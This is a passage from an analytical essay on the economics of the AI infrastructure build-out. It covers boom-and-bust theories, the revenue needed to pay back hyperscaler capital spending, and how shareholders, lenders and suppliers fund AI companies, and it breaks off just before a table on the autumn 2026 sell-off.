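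AI's place in the sequence is also unclear. Perez argued in 2024 that it is part of the information revolution, which should have had its great bubble already. If AI has instead started a sixth revolution, the same intervals would put the crash between 2040 and 2052 counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or between 2030 and 2042 counting from the advances in neural networks around 2012. The forecast depends mostly on the starting date, which historians might not settle for decades.

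### Why public budgets jump

Government spending on most subjects changes little from year to year, but occasionally it changes a lot. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this in the 1990s with their theory of punctuated equilibrium. Government leaders can attend to only a few subjects at once, so committees and agencies handle the rest, usually by making small adjustments to last year's budget. Problems can build up for years without a proper response. When an event brings a subject to the leaders' attention, they may change its budget drastically, as Congress did with fusion research in the 1970s.

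If this is right, yearly budget changes should include more tiny and very large changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would predict. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found this pattern in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. It described the pattern with a power law, a formula in which changes become rarer with size much more slowly than in a bell curve. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned that a common graphical method of detecting power laws can mislead. That weakens the case for the power law, but not the observation that very large changes are unusually common.

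Budgets can also grow steadily for a long time. Segal and Baumgartner found in a 2024 study that almost 65% of budget changes belonged to series lasting four years or more. About a fifth of the growing series produced 80% of the total increase. A programme in a long expansion can therefore look secure for years, even though large cuts remain possible.

American research budgets have been more stable than this might suggest. In a Brookings study of four decades of federal R&D, Valdivia and Clark (2016) found a fairly steady upward trend, which they attributed mainly to agencies basing each request on their own past funding. Budgets sometimes rose suddenly but eventually returned to their trend. Pielke (2025), in *Science Policy without Science or Policy*, quotes the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz's observation that since the mid-1970s civilian R&D had stayed at 10–12% of civilian discretionary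 spending, the part Congress sets each year.

Together, these findings suggest that a sudden increase in public money for AI research would probably fade, or come partly from the budgets of other sciences. An agency created to distribute the money could easily outlast the increase. The theory applies less to large cloud companies, because a chief executive can change a company's capital spending without persuading a legislature. Companies may therefore adjust their spending sooner than governments.

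### A mathematical model of AI booms and busts

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a model in which booms and busts arise without any outside shock. The model represents a group of related technologies as a network, and each technology has four quantities that change over time.

| Quantity | Rate of change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, x | bz − dx | Investment creates supply, and existing supply decays |
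| Demand, y | ry(1 − y/u) − αxy | Demand grows towards the market's capacity, and supply satisfies some of it |
| Investment, z | αxy − cz | Sales attract investment, which otherwise declines |
| Market capacity, u | σ × max(0, Σ(yₖ − y)) | Higher demand for linked technologies (yₖ) enlarges this market, which never shrinks |

The letters b, c, d and r are fixed rates. The two most important parameters are α, which sets how strongly sales attract investment, and σ, which sets how strongly growth in one technology enlarges the markets for others. The last equation has inner brackets that the published version lacks, because without them capacity would keep growing even in the calm cases, where Roman and Bertolotti report that it levels off.

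Booms and busts happen because investment takes time to create supply. High demand produces sales, which attract investment. By the time supply is large, it has used up most of the demand, so sales and investment fall. Supply then decays, demand recovers, and the process can begin again. Ecologists use similar equations to describe predators that eat most of their prey, starve, and multiply again once the prey has recovered.

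Roman and Bertolotti calculated two thresholds for α in the case of one technology with a fixed capacity of 100. Below 0.001, there is too little investment to keep the market going. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply, demand and investment settle at steady levels. Above 0.005, they rise and fall in a regular cycle. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to capacity, so a response to sales that is harmless in a small market can destabilise a large one.

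They then simulated ten technologies, each linked to five others, with α at 0.001. When σ was also 0.001, the system settled down after an initial overshoot. When σ was 0.005, it produced irregular booms and busts that generally grew larger. This may be because, under the single-market formula, cycles begin once capacity exceeds about 500 when α is 0.001, and a higher σ can push capacity past that level. In networks dominated by a few highly connected technologies, the instability began at lower values of α or σ.

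The irregular behaviour is mathematically chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Two simulations whose initial demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged. At the growth rate Roman and Bertolotti measured, such a gap doubles about every 700 units of model time. A single-market cycle near the upper threshold lasts about 450 units, so someone who knew every value in the model might still roughly forecast the next bust, but nobody knows those values for AI.

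Roman and Bertolotti chose their model's parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to real markets. A unit of model time therefore does not correspond to any number of months or years, and they call the model "not predictive in a temporal sense". They gave every technology the same parameters, though they accept that demand is hard to observe and works differently across industries. They also acknowledge that the AI winter of the 1980s involved intellectual failures, which the model leaves out. The model has no debt, interest rates or cash reserves, so a company spending its profits is no different in the model from one that needs a new loan.

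Their empirical comparison is weak. They note that the booms and busts in their model resemble sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that people traded speculatively. Their data cover 6.1 million transactions but end in April 2021, before the market's largest boom and its crash in 2022. Many models can produce an irregular series of peaks, so a visual resemblance is little evidence for theirs.

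Roman and Bertolotti's advice on diffusion, the spread of growth between technologies, is also hard to reconcile with their full model, in which high diffusion causes booms and busts. They recommend more diffusion to make AI development stable, and they partly blame low diffusion for the 1980s winter. That advice comes from a simpler version of the model without supply or investment, in which low diffusion leads to early stagnation. If both high and low diffusion can explain a winter, the occurrence of one does little to test the model.

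In the reported chaotic simulations, demand also eventually collapses to zero. In the published equations, however, any remaining demand starts growing again once supply has decayed. The permanent collapse may therefore come from the numerical simulation. It also does not match the history of AI, since the field recovered after the 1980s.

### Which theories can forecast timing

Research on credit comes closest to a forecast with a date. Economists can use current debt and asset prices to estimate the probability of a crisis within three years, although nobody has a long enough record to do this for AI companies alone. The sociology of expectations gives a date only when someone has promised results by a deadline, which funders can always extend.

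Budget data can show how often large cuts happen, but not when the next one will come. Perez's theory gives a window more than ten years wide, which shifts with the starting date. Downs and Gartner describe an order of events without fixed durations, so people can usually identify the stages only afterwards. The diffusion model could in principle forecast timing if someone fitted it to investment data and tested it on years left out of the fitting. For now, a forecaster would learn more from AI companies' debts and the income available to pay them.

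## How much revenue would the spending need to earn?

AI companies can keep building from their own income only if each round of equipment earns back its cost, plus a return for whoever financed it, before it wears out. One year of hyperscaler capex at the 2026 level needs to bring in roughly $320 billion of revenue a year over the life of the chips, but the hyperscalers' AI revenue in 2026 is probably closer to $180 billion. Estimates of the revenue needed for the whole build-out reach $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030.

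### The payback calculation

Suppose a company spends an amount K on equipment that lasts n years, and its investors want a return of r a year. If the equipment earns the same amount every year, the yearly surplus it needs after running costs is:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to set the repayments on a mortgage.

The five hyperscalers forecast about $750 billion of capex for 2026. If it is split like the campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, two-thirds ($500 billion) goes on chips and other computing equipment, and one-third ($250 billion) on buildings and power. If the chips last five years, the buildings last twenty and investors want a 10% annual return, the chips must earn $132 billion a year after running costs and the buildings $29 billion, or about $161 billion in total. If running costs such as electricity and staff take half of revenue, the companies need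 about $323 billion of revenue a year.

The table shows how the required revenue changes with the lifespan of the chips and the share of revenue spent on running costs. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Chip life | Surplus needed | Revenue needed if running costs take 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 144 | 206 | 288 | 481 |
| 5 years | 161 | 230 | 323 | 538 |
| 4 years | 187 | 267 | 374 | 624 |
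| 3 years | 230 | 329 | 461 | 768 |

The required return matters less than the life of the chips. Raising the return from 7% to 15% increases the surplus from $146 billion to $189 billion, while halving the life of the chips from six years to three adds $86 billion. Some of the $750 billion is for things other than AI. If AI accounts for $600 billion of it, every figure in the table falls by a fifth.

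But the table covers only one year of spending. If the hyperscalers spent $750 billion every year, a new set of repayments would begin each year before the old ones had ended. By the fifth year they would need a surplus of about $806 billion, which would take $1.6 trillion of revenue. After that, repayments on the chips would level off, but those on the buildings would keep growing for another fifteen years. *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* (Kshirsagar, 2026) calls these overlapping purchases "stacked vintages". This overlap is the main reason estimates for the whole build-out are so much larger than $323 billion.

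### How long AI chips last

Hyperscalers assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years, which Kshirsagar considers questionable. A chip may still work after that, but payback depends on how long it earns more than it costs to run.

New chips reduce what older ones can earn. *AI's $600B Question*, published by the venture firm Sequoia Capital in June 2024, gives the example of Nvidia's B100. Nvidia announced the chip that year with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor at a 25% higher price, so a buyer could get twice as much computing for each dollar. If rental prices fell in proportion, the older chip would earn half as much.

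The formula above assumes the same income every year, so it understates the income needed if rental prices fall. Suppose the surplus from each chip drops by 30% a year. To earn 10% a year over five years, the $500 billion of chips would need to produce a surplus of about $223 billion in their first year, instead of $132 billion. The companies would have to find customers quickly, because the chips would earn too little in their fourth and fifth years to make up for a slow start.

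Chip life also affects reported profits. Companies deduct the price of a server from their profits gradually over its expected life, a practice called depreciation, so assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look larger. David Rosenthal, who blogs as dshr (2025), quotes a calculation by *The Economist* that if investors kept valuing five large technology companies at the same multiple of profit, a three-year life would cut their combined value by $780 billion and a two-year life by $1.6 trillion.

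Depreciation charges are growing quickly. According to dshr (2026), Morgan Stanley projected that Oracle's yearly depreciation could rise from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029, or 28% of the revenue analysts expected.

Changing the accounts would not change the cash the companies have already spent, so a company could report lower profits and still get its money back. The more important dispute is about how long customers will keep paying for old chips. Cahn, the Sequoia partner who wrote *AI's $600B Question*, said in 2024 that the chip shortage had largely ended, and expected growing stockpiles to cause a fall in demand. Two years later Anthropic still had too little compute to meet demand. During a shortage, companies can easily find customers for old chips, so a useful life of five or six years is plausible for now. But if demand for AI fell, customers would abandon the oldest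 chips first, and the companies would lose useful equipment at the same time as revenue.

### Published estimates

Cahn used a simpler method than the payback formula. He doubled Nvidia's yearly revenue to include energy, buildings and other data-centre costs, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips would keep half their revenue as gross margin. His result of $600 billion implies that Nvidia's revenue was about $150 billion. The method leaves out chip life and any required return, so it gives the total revenue needed to recover one year's spending, however long that takes. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raises the figure to $1.5 trillion. Doubling $750 billion of capex gives the same figure.

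J.P. Morgan estimated in November 2025 that AI investment up to 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, in perpetuity, to earn a 10% return. It made this estimate before the companies announced plans to double their capital spending in 2026. The estimate also spreads the cost over far longer than any chip will last, which lowers the yearly figure.

In September 2026, Goldman Sachs gave two figures for different companies' revenue. According to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026), the bank calculated that the largest US builders of AI infrastructure would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even. Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* reports that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns. The second figure has to be larger because application companies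 keep part of what their users pay. The $300 billion is close to what the payback formula gives for a single year of capex, and is probably a near-term threshold.

Two Stanford economists, Bernstein and Cummings (2026), give the most detailed public calculation in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*. They estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. They assume that 60% of the spending goes on equipment that lasts five to six years, and 40% on buildings that last 39 years. Their lowest scenario requires the companies only to cover their cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders demand. Their highest scenario requires AI to be as profitable as the companies' existing businesses, and counts only the AI revenue that the companies have explicitly disclosed.

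On these assumptions, the six companies would need $520–850 billion of AI revenue next year, three to four and a half times this year's. The payback formula gives a similar figure, about $480 billion a year for $1.2 trillion of spending, assuming the same split between equipment and buildings, a five-year chip life, a 10% return and running costs of 50%.

*The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that the six companies' AI revenue would have to grow three- or fourfold every year for ten years. This can't be literally right, because tripling every year would multiply revenue by about 59,000 over the decade, and it would exceed today's US GDP in the fifth year. In the original, the large multiple applies only to next year. Bernstein and Cummings also write that revenue would have to increase 13 to 45 times in six years, but they seem to be comparing a six-year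 total with a single year's revenue.

They estimate that the companies would need $13.1–18.7 trillion in total revenue over the next decade, which accounts for the $5.7 trillion they expect the companies to spend on AI between 2026 and 2030. Starting from $180 billion a year, revenue would have to grow about 35% a year to reach the lower total and 41% to reach the higher one. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because investors value later revenue less. Such growth would still be extraordinary for companies of this size, but far slower than tripling every year.

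In 2025, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* that the AI industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. A year later it raised this to $6 trillion by 2031, according to TechRadar's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse*. Bain expects annual infrastructure spending to reach $1.5 trillion by then and assumes it will take 25% of sales, as it has at cloud companies in the past. About $4.2 trillion of the revenue would have to come from new products, many of which barely exist.

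| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue needed | Revenue per dollar of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital, 2024 | About $300 billion, one year | $600 billion | $2.00 |
| Cahn, 2026 | About $750 billion, one year | $1.5 trillion | $2.00 |
| Bernstein and Cummings, 2026 | $5.7 trillion, 2026–2030 | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years | $2.30–3.30 |
| Bain, 2026 | $1.5 trillion, in 2031 | $6 trillion in 2031 | $4.00 |

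The estimates are therefore more similar than they look from their headlines. They all put the revenue needed at between two and four dollars for each dollar of spending, and most of the remaining difference comes from how many years of spending they include.

Several analysts have produced similar figures for 2030. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by Bernstein and Cummings, reports a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist* in which the estimates range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year. Goldman expects hyperscaler capex to reach $1.4 trillion in 2028. If it stayed there for two more years, the payback formula would give about $2.7 trillion for 2030. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but the analysts rely on similar capex forecasts and accounting lives, so they could all be wrong together. According to The Indian Express' *AI's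 trillion-dollar bet*, Van Nieuwerburgh lowered his estimate of US investment up to 2032 to about $9 trillion in October, and calculated that the US AI sector would need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn 10%.

### Who could pay trillions of dollars a year

This money has to come from customers. Kshirsagar compares the build-out with three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group. AI adds $540 billion a year to US GDP by 2030 in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, AI companies would fall well short of $2.4 trillion even if American customers paid them their entire gain. In the substantial scenario, AI companies would need most of the gain, which would leave customers little reason to buy.

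The comparison is a little harsh, because hyperscalers also sell abroad and can earn money that customers already spend on something else, such as wages. The United States spends roughly $16 trillion a year on labour, and $2.4 trillion is 15% of that. Kshirsagar worries that companies with large debts to repay will favour products that replace workers over products that help them. However, in *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), George Lee of Goldman Sachs expects total spending on AI infrastructure of $7–8 trillion and thinks only new economic activity can pay for it.

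### What AI companies earn now

Published figures for AI revenue vary widely because they measure different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited totals for 2025. The lowest, $37 billion, covers what US businesses spent on generative AI. The highest, $1.478 trillion, is Gartner's figure for all AI spending worldwide. Adding up the run rates that AI vendors disclosed gives $100–135 billion.

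OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to measure because they sell little except AI. The table separates the revenue they booked from their run rates.

| | Booked revenue | Operating loss | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | – |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | – | – | More than $40 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $46 billion, from second-quarter revenue |

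OpenAI's 2025 figures come from leaked accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors treats them as reported rather than filed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported by Daily Sabah in *Anthropic's IPO* and by Hindustan Times.

A run rate projects annual revenue from a recent period rather than counting money already received, so it can mislead when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic booked about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Multiplying the second quarter by four gives $46 billion, but Peck reports a run rate above $65 billion. When revenue is rising, multiplying the latest month by twelve gives a higher figure than multiplying the whole quarter by four.

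The two developers also count sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This makes its revenue look larger than if it booked only what it kept.

The cloud companies are harder to assess because they rarely say how much of their revenue comes from AI. Amazon's cloud division booked about $129 billion of revenue in 2025 and Google's about $59 billion, but much of that came from ordinary storage, databases and computing. Bernstein and Cummings estimated AI revenue from business segments that AI may have helped to grow, and their figures imply $170–190 billion for six companies in 2026. That is well below Goldman's $300 billion, and less than 40% of the $480 billion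 a year that the formula requires for the spending since 2024.

Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to this total would count some money twice. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI received from all its customers. Adding the two amounts would give about $30 billion of "AI revenue", although customers had paid only $13 billion and investors had covered most of the rest. For the same reason, totals like the $1.354 trillion of "AI-exposed revenue" that S&P Global (2026) expects for 58 companies cannot be compared with the required revenue if those companies include both suppliers and their customers.

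To avoid this, analysts can compare the hyperscalers' AI revenue with their capex. But they still need to know whether AI developers pay their rent with money from customers or from investors. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic lost $1.76, so investors were paying much of the rent.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that spending can fall quickly relative to revenue. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, caused mainly by the rise in its valuation.

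Existing Claude customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. But this growth depends heavily on a few large buyers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract.

Anthropic has agreed to spend about $518 billion on computing, most of it over roughly a decade, and must pay for much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $52 billion a year. If compute continued to take 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $94 billion of revenue a year, twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. At its recent growth rate, it could reach that within a year, but the commitments last much longer than anyone can forecast its growth.

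### Does the spending itself show that it will pay?

Wachter and Wachter assume that the investment is sensible and calculate what companies must expect from AI to justify it. They conclude that companies must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

In their model, the AI sector's output is z^(1−α) × K^α, where z is productivity, K is capital and α is capital's share of output. Each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, so companies invest until the return on one more dollar equals the return investors require plus depreciation. The amount of capital they choose is therefore proportional to productivity. Companies that want 2.7 times as much AI capital must expect productivity to be 2.7 times as high.

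Investment has to rise by a larger factor than capital. A company that owns 100 machines and replaces 20 a year has to buy 190 to own 270 next year, more than nine times its usual order. Wachter and Wachter chose this 2.7-fold increase in capital to match their estimate of $1,090 billion of capex in 2027, compared with $155 billion in 2022.

On its own, this productivity increase would add about 5 percentage points to total US growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider further increases of the same size, which would add up to 58 points. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effects task by task and expected only 0.7 points of extra productivity growth over ten years. If the companies are right, estimates like his are far too low.

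The companies' judgment is worth taking seriously because their managers can see customers' orders, how people use AI products, and unreleased AI models, and because they are risking enormous sums. But a company can invest this much without being confident that AI will become 2.7 times as productive. Assuming that capital's share is one-third, the model gives the same investment if managers see a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold increase and a 50% chance of no increase. The spending could therefore be rational even if it has a 50% chance of ending badly.

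Managers can also be wrong. Someone applying the same method to telecoms companies in 2000 would have inferred a large rise in the productivity of fibre networks. Those companies had orders and private data too, and many of them went bankrupt.

Competition makes the inference weaker still, because a company may invest to take business from a rival or to protect its own. Suppose five companies each believe they have a one-in-five chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion. Each could reasonably spend up to $200 billion, even if all the winner's profits came from the other four's existing businesses. Their combined $1 trillion of spending would not be evidence of how much AI adds to the economy. Lichtenberg reports that Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, thinks companies at every level of the AI industry are spending partly because they fear missing out.

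AI companies might not earn enough revenue even if forecasts of productivity are correct. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When the Chips Are Down*, argues that the investment pays off only if the first companies to build AI keep a large share of its benefits. Chinese competitors offer models that do most of the same work at a much lower price. Customers could then receive most of the gains, as they did when the price of sending data collapsed after the telecoms crash. Similarly, Mark Zandi of Moody's says in Pringle (2026), *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*, that investors judged the internet's economic potential correctly but many of them still lost money.

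Share prices don't show whether the spending will earn enough revenue either. Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a share price can stay above the value of a company's expected profits for as long as buyers expect to resell at a higher price. A company with expensive shares can raise money cheaply by selling more of them, so optimistic investors can fund data centres that future profits would not justify.

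Covello predicted in 2024 that the hyperscalers would restrain their spending if their shares did poorly for long enough. In June 2026 he said that their shares had done poorly and they had spent more. Their managers may have seen demand that shareholders could not, or they may have been afraid to stop before their rivals did. Capex figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

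## Who could stop paying, and what would make them stop?

Funders who lose patience with AI can usually withhold new money much faster than they can recover what they have already spent. A hyperscaler can stop ordering chips within weeks, but it has to keep paying rent on the data centres it has leased. The table compares the main groups of funders.

| Funder | How they withdraw | How fast | Likely trigger |
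|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and controlling founders | Cut capex | Weeks for new orders, years for signed leases | Weak sales, or trouble raising money |
| Shareholders | Sell their shares, or refuse to buy new ones | At once, though the company keeps what it has already raised | Spending that grows faster than income |
| Bond investors | Refuse to buy new bonds, or demand more interest | Days | A lower credit rating |
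| Private lenders | Refuse to renew loans | When a loan comes due, often within five years | Missed payments, or a fall in the value of the collateral |
| Venture and sovereign funds | Skip the next funding round | Months | Lower valuations, or other uses for the money |

### How control affects patience

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can't outvote them. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so investors there could in principle elect a board that spends less.

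Self-driving cars help test whether control makes a company patient, because several companies funded them for years without profit. Alphabet kept Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026.

Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 after it failed to attract new investors. Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars were still a long way off. Volkswagen had committed $2.6 billion to Argo, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors (GM) spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permit after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

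Founder control can't fully explain these decisions. The Ford family holds 40% of the votes at Ford, and the Porsche and Piëch families hold a majority at Volkswagen, yet both companies gave up. The size of the losses relative to profit probably mattered at least as much. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $4.4 billion in 2024, about 4% of Alphabet's operating profit. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, more than a fifth of GM's adjusted operating profit. Waymo had also made more progress by then, which gave Alphabet more reason to continue.

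Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is a clearer case of a founder's patience. Meta's annual reports give its losses:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, $ billions | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Share of the operating profit from Meta's apps | 17% | 18% | 32% | 26% | 20% | 19% |

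In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital asked Meta in an open letter to limit this spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg let the losses keep growing, but he cut other spending after Meta's shares had fallen by about three-quarters from their 2021 peak. Meta dismissed 11,000 employees that November and spent $28 billion on capex in 2023, instead of the $34–39 billion it had planned. A controlling founder can therefore protect a favourite project, but a large enough fall in the share price can still reduce the company's total spending.

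Zuckerberg's favourite project is now AI, and it costs far more than Reality Labs. That division lost about $84 billion in six years, and Meta now spends that much on capital expenditure in about seven months. At that rate, even a founder who never loses patience needs other people's money.

### From cash flow to debt

Lenders used to have little influence over the hyperscalers, which paid for their data centres with cash from their own businesses. *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, dates the end of this self-funding to the third quarter of 2025, when capital spending at the largest technology companies first exceeded their operating cash flow. That date looks early, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta still had combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion that quarter, according to Finance.ua. But the companies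 borrowed more than $100 billion in late 2025, and in 2026 the five hyperscalers' capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow.

Analysts expect the gap to last. A Reuters analysis in Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) found that the five companies' operating cash flow would grow by about $340 billion from 2025 to 2027, while their capex would grow by $534 billion. The rating agency S&P expects the five companies plus SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

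A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many insurers and pension funds have rules against buying debt rated below investment grade, known as junk. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are rated far above junk, but The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reported in July that S&P had downgraded Oracle to one notch above it. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, up from 47% four years earlier. Another downgrade could abruptly reduce the number of investors able to buy its bonds, even if its business had barely changed.

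Smaller companies often borrow from private credit funds, which make loans directly and usually hold them until repayment. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), estimates that these funds have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all private credit lending. It projects $300–600 billion by 2030. The bulletin defines "AI-related" broadly, including cloud and big-data companies.

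Most private credit funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, so investors can't all withdraw at once as depositors do in a bank run. The danger comes when loans mature. The average AI loan lasts 4.7 years, so a company that took out a loan of that length in late 2025 has to repay or refinance it by about mid-2030. If the recovery in cash flow that S&P expects came a year or two late, many companies would become what Minsky called speculative borrowers, or worse, because they would need new loans while they were still short of cash.

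Aldasoro and colleagues also conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk of AI companies or shareholders overestimate the rewards. Private lenders charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as they charge other borrowers, while AI companies' share prices imply extraordinary profits. But both prices could be reasonable. Only shareholders gain from a huge success, so a company with a small chance of enormous profits can be worth a lot to them and still be an ordinary credit risk. The average private loan to an AI company is also only $169 million, so most of these borrowers are not the very large companies whose share prices attract attention.

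### Hyperion

Large companies can also borrow through a separate company that owns the data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta did this for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value.

Meta will rent the campus under five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029. At each renewal it can leave all or part of the site. The joint venture would then sell that part, and Meta would have to pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum. This guarantee protects the lenders, who therefore depend more on Meta's ability to pay than on demand for the building. But Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI had collapsed. Other tenants would be leaving too and data centres would sell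 for very little, so Meta would owe the most under the guarantee when it was least able to pay.

The joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the extra cost because the debt stays off its balance sheet, which helps Meta keep the high valuation of a software company.

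Other hyperscalers also owe more than their balance sheets show. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among them, $660 billion of which was off their balance sheets. Across the industry, Morgan Stanley expected outside capital to pay for more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' additional compute between 2025 and 2028.

### Investors in the AI developers

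Venture and sovereign funds can't easily sell their stakes before a company goes public, so they exert pressure mainly by refusing to join the next funding round. Venture funding can shrink quickly. US venture investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $41 billion in 2001, according to the National Venture Capital Association. If investors refuse to join a round, a developer that is losing money must find customers or another funder before its cash runs out.

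Sovereign funds have no outside investors who can withdraw money, but their governments may need the money for something else. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, reduced the stated value of its giant construction projects by $8 billion at the end of 2024, as costs rose and oil revenue came under pressure. Several Gulf funds have invested in AI developers, so a long fall in oil prices could reduce funding for frontier AI even if the technology was doing well.

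Anthropic no longer depends much on these funds. It had $131 billion when it filed to list, and it raised about $105 billion more in November 2026. Even with no revenue, that cash would cover more than four years of its computing commitments, which average about $52 billion a year. OpenAI is more exposed because it is still private and lost $20.9 billion in 2025. It was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

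### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Part of Anthropic's new money came from companies that sell it chips and computing power, or supply those that do. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the public one (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also backing a $95 billion share sale that Meta announced in October, according to Finance.ua.

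Critics call it circular financing when a chipmaker funds its own customers. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, and the customer spends the money on its chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra revenue, although it supplied the money itself. At a gross margin of 75%, close to Nvidia's, the chips cost it only $2.5 billion to supply. If it could not have sold them to anyone else, it comes out ahead unless the shares lose at least three-quarters of their value.

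Suppliers that invest in AI developers have good reason to stay patient longer than other investors. Their support could keep spending going after ordinary demand weakens, which would make the weakness harder to see. But developers are currently short of chips, so most of the chips bought with that support would probably have sold anyway.

These stakes also distort reported profits. Amazon (2026) recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments in the first quarter of 2026. In its second-quarter release, it reported net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mostly from Anthropic. These gains came from a higher valuation of Anthropic and brought in no cash to pay for chips. If Anthropic's value fell sharply, Amazon would report a loss on its stake and could lose income from a large cloud customer at the same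 time.

### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 tested shareholders' patience. Finance.ua, citing the *Financial Times*, gives the cash flow of the four largest spenders. The last column shows how much each would have had to cut capital spending to avoid negative free cash flow.

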